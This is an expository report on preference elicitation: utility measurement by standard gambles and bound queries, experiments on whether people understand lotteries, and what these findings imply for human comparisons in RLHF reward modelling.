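# Can people judge the outcomes they are asked to rank? An assumption in preference elicitation and its failure for advanced AI

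## What preference elicitation asks of the people who answer

Preference elicitation means asking people questions and inferring what they want from the answers. Decision analysts use it to advise patients, health economists to compare treatments, and software designers to fit a program to its user. Companies that train language models use a version of it when they show people two responses from a model and ask which is better.

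All of these methods assume that people understand the outcomes and gambles they compare well enough for their answers to reveal what they value. This report calls that the comprehension assumption. The assumption is trivial when the choice is between tea and coffee, but it matters more when a patient compares a disability she has never had with a drug that might kill her, or when someone has ten minutes to compare two long computer programs.

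An adviser on a risky decision needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much the person deciding would like or dislike it. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, regard the probabilities as easier to obtain, since experts and data can supply them. Preferences differ from person to person, so the adviser has to learn them afresh each time.

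### Utilities from choices between gambles

The theory behind most of this work goes back to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. In their theorem, an outcome is a complete description of one way things could turn out, and a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a stated probability. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, which is found by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results.

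Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person has such a function if her preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: her preference between two lotteries survives when someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

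The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so analysts usually assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best.

The proof also shows how to measure utility. For any outcome x, continuity implies that there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between having x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. We define the utility of x as p. By independence, we can then replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since she wants the best outcome to be as likely as possible, she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

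The proof starts from her preferences and includes no check on how she understood the outcomes. A person who pictures a medical condition wrongly can still satisfy all four conditions. The recipe then produces a valid utility function for the medical condition as she imagined it.

### One utility, measured two ways

The question in the proof is called the standard gamble: at what p are you indifferent? Chajewska and her co-authors give the usual medical wording: imagine you have a health condition that limits your activities in a certain way, and a new drug, taken once, cures it p percent of the time and otherwise causes a painless death. Would you take it?

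Suppose full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, and a patient is indifferent between living with her condition and taking the drug when the chance of a cure is 80 percent. The drug then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Since she is indifferent between the two, her condition also has a utility of 0.8.

An adviser can now use that number for decisions she was never asked about. Suppose an operation offers a 50 percent chance of full health, a 45 percent chance of no change and a 5 percent chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.86, which is higher than the 0.8 for living with the condition, so the adviser recommends surgery. But suppose she imagined the condition as worse than she would find it, and would have answered 0.95 if she had pictured it accurately. The operation's expected utility is then 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.93,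 which is lower than 0.95, so she should decline.

Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, say it is practically impossible to name an exact indifference point with confidence, and favour a yes-or-no question called the bound query. The analyst picks a value of p and asks whether the person would prefer the gamble to the outcome. "Yes" means the outcome's utility is at most p, and "no" means it is at least p. Three bound queries, each with p at the midpoint of the remaining range, narrow down the same patient's utility as follows.

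| Chance of a cure offered | Would she take the drug? | Utility of the condition now lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.875 | Yes | 0.75 and 0.875 |

(Some researchers put the question the other way round. In Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, "yes" means that the person prefers the outcome, and so gives a lower bound.)

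A fourth question would offer 0.8125, little more than one percentage point from her true indifference point. Chajewska and her co-authors note that answers are most reliable far from that point and least reliable right beside it. A late mistake does little harm because it misplaces a bound only slightly. But if the patient misreads the opening question and says yes, every later question in this halving scheme falls below 0.5, and the procedure never gets back to 0.8.

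### How AI researchers took up the questions

Researchers who build decision-making software adopted these questions because a program that plans on someone's behalf needs that person's utilities. They worried mainly about the number of questions. In the prenatal-testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues studied, a woman chooses one of two diagnostic tests, which differ in accuracy and risk of miscarriage, or no test. The model has 108 outcomes, far too many to ask her about a separate series of gambles for each.

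Their method starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women's answers, and asks whichever bound query would most improve the expected decision. It stops once the expected loss from acting on the current estimate falls below a threshold. They tested it on utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. Under the looser of two thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and under the stricter one 5.9 to 9.0. The questions were also easy, since the first was on average 0.41 away from the woman's indifference point on a scale of length 1.

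That saves a lot of effort. But the test treated the women's recorded utilities as the truth, so it could not show whether they had understood the 108 outcomes. The paper reports that practitioners had noticed that women who personally knew a child with Down's syndrome tended to rate outcomes involving such a child as less desirable. The authors suggest adding this to the distribution as one more variable, but a distribution over answers can't show which women were better placed to judge.

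*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) extends the approach to planning over many steps. A Markov decision process is a model made up of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each pairing of situation and action. The researchers asked bound queries about the rewards ("is this reward at least b?"), which an analyst can recast as standard gambles. They chose queries about the rewards that could most affect the worst-case loss. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, they found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 queries on average. In a computing problem with 900 pairings, they had to ask about only 12 percent of them.

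No human took part. In the random problems, the answers came from a reward function that the researchers had generated, so they were correct by construction. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm for choosing questions, but it does not test the comprehension assumption.

Hui and Boutilier remark that most work on preference elicitation, in both AI and behavioural decision theory, assumes that people "know" their preferences beforehand, although users have often never encountered or even considered the situations in the questions. Their remedy was to let people try out a software interface before answering. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a psychology chapter on measuring unsettled values, similarly describes it as an article of faith among students of judgment that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out without distortion.

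### Four abilities behind an answer

"Knowing one's preferences" covers several different skills, and a person can have some of them without the others.

The person answering has to understand the description of the outcome, which gets harder as the description gets longer. Braziunas and Boutilier cite the finding that people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes at a time. They therefore ask mostly local questions, which vary a few attributes and hold the rest at a reference level. The analyst still has to ask some questions about whole outcomes to learn how much one group of attributes matters relative to another.

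The respondent also has to understand the probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent between $10 for certain and a 60 percent chance of $20. If $20 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the standard gamble gives $10 a utility of 0.6. But if she treats 60 percent as though it were 50, she values $10 at 0.5, half as much as $20. Her answer is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't tell from it whether she dislikes risk or misjudges odds.

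The respondent must also foresee how she will value the outcome once she has it. Hui and Boutilier distinguish predicted utility, how much people expect to like an outcome, from experienced utility, how much they like it when it happens, and cite evidence that the two differ systematically. A patient might understand the description of a condition and all the numbers about a drug and still be wrong about what living with the condition would be like for her.

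The remaining ability is foreseeing what an option will cause. People don't need it in a textbook standard gamble, because an outcome is by definition a complete description that already includes the consequences. They do need it when they judge actions, situations or plans. Regan and Boutilier worry that a user asked only about a situation's immediate reward may call it good because of the situations it makes reachable. They leave the problem unsolved but suggest asking people to compare whole trajectories, meaning sequences of situations and actions. They add that trajectories may contain irrelevant detail and that summaries might be easier to judge.

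### The same question about AI outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a leading method for making language models behave as people want, uses a task similar to comparing two stretches of behaviour. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) outlines three stages. Evaluators compare pairs of responses to a prompt and indicate which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses as highly as possible.

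To get from choices to scores, developers need a theory of how people choose. The canonical one, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a hidden value r, and the chance that an evaluator prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability that an evaluator picks A over B depends only on the difference between their values. If the values are equal, the evaluator is equally likely to pick either. If A's value is higher by 1, the probability of picking A is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88 percent. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

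A standard gamble measures strength of preference by how much risk a person will accept, while a Bradley-Terry model measures it by how reliably people choose one response over another. If evaluators split 88 to 12 between two responses, the responses' fitted scores differ by about 2. If they split evenly, the difference is zero, whether the responses are equally good or nobody could tell which was better.

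*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference in reward matters, and each comparison is independent of the others. People violate these assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes cyclic preferences, which arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons, and evaluators whose tastes differ in ways that pairwise choices alone cannot identify. Neither problem concerns whether evaluators understand what they are comparing, but developers rely on that understanding when they treat a number that predicts choices as a measure of a response's quality. If evaluators reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher r, and the formula still fits their choices very well.

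RLHF also changes how much each of the four abilities matters. Evaluators rarely see stated probabilities, so difficulty with probabilities usually matters less. Foreseeing what an option will cause matters much more, because a response is not an outcome in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. The value of a program or medical advice depends on what happens when somebody runs or follows it, and the evaluator has to work that out from the text.

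### Three ways an answer can fail

When an answer doesn't reflect what a person values, it matters a good deal how it went wrong.

Random error is the mildest case. A tired evaluator sometimes clicks the wrong button, but is equally likely to err in either direction. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an evaluator who is sometimes fully committed and at other times labels at random. Suppose she labels at random a fifth of the time, on a pair where committed evaluators choose A 88 percent of the time. A's share falls to about 80 percent and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to 1.4, but A still comes out ahead, and with enough answers the developer can be sure of that. Random error does even less harm to numerical answers, because averaging reduces it. If a patient's answers scatter evenly and independently around 0.8 with a standard deviation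 of 0.1, the average of 25 of them has a standard deviation of 0.02.

Systematic error pushes answers in one direction. If everyone pictures a condition as worse than it is and answers 0.15 too low, the average settles at 0.65 instead of 0.80, and more answers only make the analyst more confident in the wrong number. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of such a bias in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. This is decent evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise. It doesn't show which half was right, and the scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since a rater who puts nearly everything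 close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

People sometimes have no preference to report and answer only because someone asked. In PRISM, another dataset of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found an evaluator who had rated a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100. The average, 53, does not measure a preference. They examined 44 cases in which a person had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real attitude. Because these cases were selected for inconsistency, they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in RLHF data overall. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences.

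Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering, which places it between a settled preference and none at all. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, drew the idea from studies in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers. Such answers still carry some information. If someone picks A in three quarters of the settings where she faces the choice, Ghafouri and colleagues would call that a weak preference and train on it. But that fraction depends on which settings the researchers used, and collecting more answers in the same settings doesn't change this.

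Asking the same question twice exposes careless answers and answers with no preference behind them, since both tend to change. But an evaluator who misses the same flaw in a program every time will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal a stable misunderstanding like this.

Collecting more answers reduces only random error. To address other errors, researchers can work on query design, which covers the choice of questions, their form and their presentation but leaves the person's ability to judge unchanged. They can also try to improve that ability. Methods that help people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge well unaided are called scalable oversight.

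## Experiments on whether people understand lotteries

Health researchers have probably used the standard gamble more than anyone else, and they learned early on that its answers can contradict each other.

### Standard gambles in health research

In theory, the utility of a condition doesn't depend on which two outcomes the analyst puts in the gamble, as long as the condition lies between them. Take the earlier patient, whose condition has a utility of 0.8. Suppose the analyst replaces death in the gamble with a severe disability that the patient gives a utility of 0.5. At her new indifference point p, the gamble must be worth as much as her condition, so p + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.8, which gives p = 0.6. If she answers 0.75 instead, the same condition comes out at 0.875, which is inconsistent with the earlier 0.8.

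In *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* (1982), Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues used gambles to measure the utilities of 64 patients, and found that the utilities changed when they changed the outcomes in the gamble. The patients may have misjudged the probabilities, or they may have understood the gambles and still violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, for example because even a small chance of death weighed on them more than expected utility allows. Their answers don't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same answers.

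*Assessing Values for Health* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) tested how well 96 women handled numbers and asked them to value their own current health. Among the least numerate women, utilities from the standard gamble bore no sensible relation to how healthy they said they were, but their marks on a simple scale fitted their descriptions well. They evidently knew how healthy they were, so the gamble seems to have been the obstacle. The sample was small, though, and numerate people differ from others in schooling and many other ways.

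### A lottery with the risk taken out

Experiments with money have an advantage over experiments with health because everyone knows what $25 is. But when someone turns down a favourable bet, the experimenter can't call it a mistake, since the person may simply dislike risk.

The best-known account of how people value bets is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People tend to pay more than $2.50 for a 10 percent chance of $25 and less than $22.50 for a 90 percent chance. Their attitude to risk reverses for losses, so they tend to overpay to escape an unlikely loss and gamble to avoid a likely one. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. In prospect theory it arises because people act as though small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses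 more heavily than gains of the same size.

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (*American Economic Review*, 2024), Oprea tested whether these are tastes or mistakes. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes. In one task, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is 10 × $25 / 100 = $2.50, with no risk.

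The mirror pays $2.50 for certain, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. A person who takes $2 over the mirror loses 50 cents, and one who takes the mirror over $5 loses $2.50. Any valuation other than $2.50 is therefore a mistake, whatever the person's tastes.

In the main run, 184 participants each valued twelve lotteries and the twelve matching mirrors. They used a price list, a table in which every row offers a choice between the boxes and a sure amount that rises by $1 from row to row. The row where a participant switches to the sure amount shows roughly what the boxes are worth to them.

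People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries, overvaluing the one that paid $2.50 and undervaluing the one that paid $22.50. Oprea found the fourfold pattern 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion about 80 percent as strong. People whose mirror valuations leaned further toward prospect theory tended to have lottery valuations that did too (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14 percent of participants behaved as a pure theory of risk preferences predicts, showing the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

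The results hardly changed when Oprea described the tasks with 4 boxes instead of 100, so difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to explain them. He suggests that people take a shortcut to avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly. Students who played for five times the stakes did better. The fourfold pattern shrank in both versions, and loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54 percent of its strength in lotteries.

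Oprea also ran the experiment with a different procedure, in which participants state a value directly and a randomly drawn price determines whether they trade. Switching procedures changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, which matters for anyone who derives utilities from such answers.

### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu responded in 2025 with a re-analysis of the data, which Simonsohn summarised on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Participants had answered four multiple-choice comprehension questions about a lottery and four about the corresponding mirror, and could retry each question until they got it right. Three quarters made at least one error. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly what they paid out, but still valued lotteries in line with prospect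 theory.

The re-analysis also counted people who valued a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of $25, which makes no sense under any theory of preferences. About 3 percent of participants in earlier studies had done something similar, compared with 21 percent in Oprea's. Among his participants with perfect comprehension scores, the rate was 12.4 percent, still higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports a far higher rate for mirrors, with 55 percent of subjects valuing 90 boxes of $25 below 10 boxes of $25. The two analyses must differ in whom or what they counted, so the extent of the confusion is uncertain. Both attribute the odd mirror valuations mainly to confused or random answers.

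Confusion can produce this orderly pattern even if confused people answer at random. Suppose 100 people value the two mirrors on a price list running from $0 to $25. Seventy of them understand the task perfectly. The other thirty don't understand it at all and switch at a random row, so their answers spread evenly over the list and average $12.50.

| What the mirror pays | Mean of the 70 who understand | Mean of the 30 who guess | Mean of all 100 | Median of all 100 |
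|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $12.50 | $5.50 | $2.50 |
| $22.50 | $22.50 | $12.50 | $19.50 | $22.50 |

Judging by the means, people overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, but none of the 100 has this tendency. Random error averages out only if answers are as likely to be too high as too low. Near the bottom of a price list, most wrong answers are too high because there is little room for answers below the right one.

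Suppose these were lotteries and the analyst used the means to estimate a utility function, setting the utility of $25 to 1 and the utility of $0 to 0. A 10 percent chance of $25 has an expected utility of 0.1, so the analyst would give $5.50 a utility of 0.1. If the people who understood the task value money in proportion to its amount, the correct figure is 5.50 / 25 = 0.22. For a 90 percent chance, the analyst would give $19.50 a utility of 0.9 when it should be 0.78.

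The same thing can happen with health. Suppose everyone in a group of patients would give a mild condition a utility of 0.95 if they understood the standard gamble, but a fifth of them don't and guess instead, with guesses averaging 0.5. The group's mean is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. With a true utility of 0.95, these patients should decline the operation from the earlier example, which carried a 5 percent chance of death. But an adviser who relied on the mean of 0.86 would value the operation at about 0.89 and recommend it.

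A single two-way choice is less prone to this problem. When people choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10 percent chance of $25, random answers split evenly and don't imitate prospect theory. Data Colada describes an experiment by Wu that used such choices. About half the participants took the 10 percent lottery, and people were more willing to gamble on unlikely gains than on likely ones. There was no such difference with mirrors. However, Oprea cites another follow-up, by Ferdinand Vieider, in which people made nearly the same two-way choices with mirrors as with lotteries. Linking several bound queries by halving also removes much of the protection, since a person who answers all of them at random still ends up with an average utility of 0.5.

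### Means, medians and training questions

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, accepts that median mirror valuations among people with perfect comprehension scores are at or near the correct value. But he shows that the group's mean valuations differ from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory in all ten tasks that measure the two patterns. About three quarters of the errors are in that direction, and people's errors on mirrors still predict their behaviour with lotteries. He argues that the median does not reflect this skew because it happens to fall among the people who answered exactly right.

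Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that the medians for the individual tasks are very stable. When he resampled the data 150 times, most of the mirror medians never changed. But few participants gave values near the mean. For the mirror that pays $2.50, only about 3 percent of those with perfect scores did.

The table above is compatible with both sets of results, so the choice of statistic matters less than it seems to. Thirty people guessing would change the means but not the medians. Their errors would also be lopsided, since a random value between $0 and $25 for a mirror worth $2.50 is too high nine times out of ten. So the fact that most errors go in the direction prospect theory predicts is not good evidence that people use a particular shortcut. Showing that would take errors that random answers can't explain, such as a cluster of valuations at $4 or $5.

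Oprea is more persuasive about the comprehension questions, which he wrote to teach participants rather than test them. Participants got feedback after each mistake and had no incentive to answer correctly on the first try. On the mirror questions, the error rate fell by more than half from the first relevant question to the last, and only 10 percent of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery. He also points out that participants who made more comprehension errors gave valuations further from expected value for both lotteries and mirrors. If their only problem had been mistaking mirrors for lotteries, their lottery valuations should have been unaffected. He concludes that the errors mostly reflect low effort.

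That is probably right about many of the 75 percent, but it doesn't make the lottery answers a good guide to what people value, because inattentive and confused people both end up somewhere in the middle of the price list. The two sides disagree about earlier research. Banki and colleagues think Oprea's experiment was unusually confusing and so reveals little about the many studies that found the fourfold pattern with simpler questions. The difference in the rate of senseless answers, 3 percent versus 21 percent, supports them on this.

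Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, makes a separate objection to Oprea. He accepts that people can treat riskless amounts as they treat lotteries, but says that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky derived the theory from general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes rather than absolute levels, and expected these to operate without risk too. They also wrote that the resulting choices would have "normatively unacceptable consequences". On Wakker's reading, Oprea refuted a claim they never made, that the fourfold pattern reflects what people rationally want.

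Wakker and Oprea agree that a large part of the fourfold pattern is irrational, and this matters more for preference elicitation than their dispute does. An adviser who takes lottery choices at face value will include the irrational part in the estimate of the person's utilities. Wakker says that the adviser can use prospect theory to estimate that part and remove it. This is one of several remedies that do not change the person's understanding.

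### Difficulty that looks like risk aversion

Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, measured how hard different pairs of lotteries are to compare. They paid people a fixed bonus for identifying which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, a question with a correct answer, and recorded the error rates on 2,220 problems. They then combined the features of the problems that best predicted errors into an index that anyone can compute for a new pair of lotteries.

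The most important feature is called excess dissimilarity. Each lottery in a pair has a curve showing the probability of receiving at most $0, at most $1, and so on. The area between the two curves measures how different the lotteries are, and the excess is that area minus the difference in expected value. For example, $10 for certain and an even chance of $8 or $12 have the same expected value, and the area between their curves is 2, so the excess is 2. If the even chance is instead between $0 and $20, the expected values are still equal but the excess rises to 10.

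By this measure, the standard gamble is close to the hardest possible question, because people must compare a certain outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes on the scale. Enke and Shubatt's problems used money, so one can only guess that the same holds for health.

Enke and Shubatt applied their index to about one million decisions on 11,000 problems. People who faced the same problem more than once contradicted themselves more often when the index was high (a correlation of 0.56 across problems). The share of contradictory answers was 35 to 39 percentage points higher for the most complex problems than for the simplest. Complexity explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in apparent errors as closeness to indifference did. Keeping questions easy by avoiding the person's indifference point, as Chajewska and colleagues tried to do, therefore addresses only one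 source of error, and perhaps the smaller one.

This noise can look like a dislike of risk. Suppose people care only about expected value and must choose between $10 for certain and a lottery worth $12 on average. If the lottery is simple, perhaps 95 percent choose it. If its prizes are spread widely and many people can't work out what it is worth, their choices move closer to an even split, and the share falls to, say, 70 percent. An analyst who saw fewer people choose the riskier lottery would infer that they dislike risk. If the sure payment were $14, the same confusion would raise the share who choose the lottery from 5 to 30 percent, and people would seem to enjoy risk.

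Outside the bonus task, nobody knows which lottery a person truly prefers, so Enke and Shubatt assume that whatever makes expected values hard to compare also makes personal preferences hard to work out. They found some support for this assumption, as people reported being less sure of their choices when the index was high. Still, the index measures difficulty, so it can't show that a particular choice was wrong.

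### Asking people what the lottery pays

A more direct approach is to ask people what they think they are choosing between. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) recruited 999 people for their main experiment and described each option as a bag of coloured tickets, one of which would be drawn. Some participants had to fill in a table before every choice with the probability of each colour and the amount it paid.

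When the options involved risk, 11 percent of the tables contained an error, so most people could correctly state the contents of a simple lottery. In a typical task they chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's expected value in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so somebody who guessed, or who cared only about expected value, would choose it half the time. People chose it 74 percent of the time. The figure was 75 percent when their table was correct and 67 percent when it was incorrect. Random choice would pull these figures towards 50 percent, so it can't explain the caution, and neither can misreading the lottery.

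They also tested independence, the condition that lets analysts replace any lottery with an equivalent standard gamble. For example, one choice was between $23 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $30. Multiplying both chances by 0.2 gives a choice between a 20 percent chance of $23 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Independence requires anyone who takes the $23 in the first choice to take the chance of $23 in the second. Across all such pairs, people picked the safer option 15 percentage points less often in the second version. The gap was 15 points among choices with correct tables and 8 among those with incorrect ones. Some people therefore understand a gamble and still don't choose as expected utility theory requires, so inconsistent utilities don't prove that people misunderstood, and clearer explanations may not remove the inconsistency.

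Bernheim and colleagues also included riskless tasks, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, shown as a formula such as 0.8 × $30. People got 23 percent of the tables for these tasks wrong, about twice the rate for the real lotteries. Those who filled in the tables only after making all their choices picked the smaller payment 24 percent of the time, and their mistakes resembled their choices under risk, much as Oprea had found. Those who filled in each table before choosing did so 11 percent of the time, and the resemblance was much weaker. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the resemblance came mainly from people who mistook the riskless tasks for risky ones. Their tasks differed from Oprea's, but this is good evidence for Banki and colleagues' explanation.

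About a quarter of the wrong choices in the riskless tasks came from people who had just filled in the table correctly. They had written down what both options paid and then chosen the smaller amount, perhaps because they didn't trust their multiplication. This mistake may well be more common with two lotteries, where even people with a correct table still have to weigh several prizes against their probabilities.

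All these checks depend on the experimenter knowing everything each option contains. Oprea could call a valuation of $5 a mistake because the mirror paid $2.50, and Bernheim and colleagues could mark a table right or wrong because they had filled the bags themselves. No one can draw up such a table for life after a stroke, or for everything a long computer program will do once people start using it. The experiments therefore show that a sizeable minority of people misread even short, fully described gambles, but they don't measure how often people misunderstand outcomes that nobody can describe in full. The 11 percent figure would be a poor guess at that rate, since it comes from bags with three or four colours of ticket.

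An analyst who has no table to mark might ask people how confident they are in their choices. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants why they were less than fully confident in some of their choices. For half of the risky choices, the main reason was that they couldn't know what the option they had chosen would pay. In those cases, people seem to have been reporting doubt about their luck, so their answers are weak evidence of how well they had decided.

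Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, repeated the exercise with 206 people and got almost the same result. They then asked those who gave this reason what they meant. In 74 percent of cases, people said that not knowing the payoff made it hard to tell which option was best for them, so they did have doubts about the decision. But Enke and Graeber don't recommend confidence as a general detector of mistakes either. In some of Enke's earlier experiments, people who felt certain were often wrong, while those who were very uncertain were right.

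## Experiments on making the questions easier to answer

Much of the confusion in the experiments on gambles came from how researchers asked the question. In Oprea's study, changing the procedure affected people's valuations more than removing the risk did, and Enke and Shubatt could predict from a pair of lotteries how often people would contradict themselves. An analyst should therefore be able to get better answers from the same people by improving the questions.

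The person asking the questions may also need fewer answers than expected, because she only has to know someone's preferences well enough to make the decision at hand. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give the example of a traveller choosing among flights that all cost between $500 and $510. There is no need to ask the traveller how much he cares about money.

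### A few attributes at a time

Analysts who ask local questions, about one or a few attributes at a time, have to combine the answers afterwards. The simplest way is to assume that utility is a weighted sum:

u = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

Each v is a local scale for one attribute, running from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and each λ is that attribute's weight in the total.

Suppose a health condition varies in pain (none, moderate or severe) and in walking (normal, with a stick or not at all). The analyst first asks whether the patient would rather have moderate pain for certain or a gamble between no pain and severe pain, with walking the same either way. If she is indifferent when the chance of no pain is 0.7, moderate pain scores 0.7 on the pain scale. Her answer to a similar question about walking gives walking with a stick a score of 0.6 on the walking scale.

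The two scales aren't comparable yet, because going from severe pain to none may matter more to her than regaining the ability to walk. To find out, the analyst has to ask about whole outcomes. Would she rather have no pain but be unable to walk, or take a gamble between the best outcome (no pain, normal walking) and the worst (severe pain, no walking)? If she is indifferent at 0.55, pain has a weight of 0.55 and walking gets the remaining 0.45. The utility of moderate pain and a stick is then

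0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.655.

Three answers were enough to calculate utilities for all nine combinations. Ten attributes with three levels each would give 59,049 combinations, and 19 answers would be enough for those, with ten about the middle levels and nine about the weights.

Mistakes about the weights have large effects, though. If the patient wrongly answers 0.35 instead of 0.55 to the whole-outcome question, the utility of being pain-free but unable to walk falls from 0.55 to 0.35, while the utility of severe pain with normal walking rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The ranking of the two outcomes reverses even though she answered both local questions correctly.

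The weighted sum also requires her to be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same chances for each attribute taken separately. Suppose the attributes are freedom from pain and the ability to walk. An even chance of keeping both or losing both must then be as good to her as an even chance of losing only the first or only the second. Many people would surely prefer the second lottery, because they would be certain of keeping one of them.

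In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) relax this condition by allowing attributes that affect each other to share a group. Because an attribute can belong to several groups, the analyst could add 5 to one group's score and subtract 5 from another's without changing the total, so a group's score means nothing by itself. To avoid this problem when asking about some attributes, they set every other attribute in those attributes' groups to a default level. They prove that the remaining attributes then make no difference to the answer, so the analyst needn't mention them.

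She still needs up to two whole-outcome questions per group to set the weights, and these can be very strange. Ha and Haddawy describe a program for choosing how to manage deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. The attributes are death, bleeding, a clot reaching the lungs, and cost. To find the weight of bleeding, the analyst asks the person to compare a gamble with a certain outcome. The gamble leads to either the best outcome or the worst, in which all three medical events happen and the bill is $50,000. The certain outcome is the same as the worst but without the bleeding, so the person has to judge how much better it is to die without bleeding first.

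### Questions that could change the decision

An analyst can avoid many difficult questions by asking, as Chajewska and colleagues did, only those whose answers might improve the decision. The usual measure is a question's expected value of information:

value = P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now)

Take the patient who was considering an operation with a 50 percent chance of full health, a 45 percent chance of no change and a 5 percent chance of death. Suppose her adviser thinks the utility of her condition is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. The average is 0.8, which gives the operation an expected utility of 0.86, so at present he would recommend it.

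Asking whether the utility is above 0.8 would halve the range, but neither answer would change his recommendation. If it is above 0.8, it averages 0.9 and the operation is still slightly better, at 0.905. If it isn't, the operation is clearly better. The question therefore has no value on its own. Asking whether the utility is above 0.9 is more useful. There is a one in four chance that it is, in which case it averages 0.95 and she should decline. Otherwise it averages 0.75 and the operation is worth about 0.84. The value of this question is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.8375 − 0.86, or about 0.006.

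This approach works well when the patient is merely unsure. If her utility is really 0.9, she will find the question hard, but her answer hardly matters because the two options are almost equally good for her. The approach works poorly when her answer has nothing to do with her utility, as when she guesses. If the adviser believes her guess, he will advise against the operation half the time, and expected utility will fall from 0.86 to 0.83, a loss about five times the gain he was hoping for. He could allow for guessing in the calculation, but he would need to know how often people guess.

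Braziunas and Boutilier simulated this approach on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars. Choosing questions by their value cut the loss from an imperfect recommendation by at least half within 50 questions, while choosing them at random cut it by at most a fifth, even after 100. After 20 to 30 questions, on average, no single further answer could have changed the recommendation.

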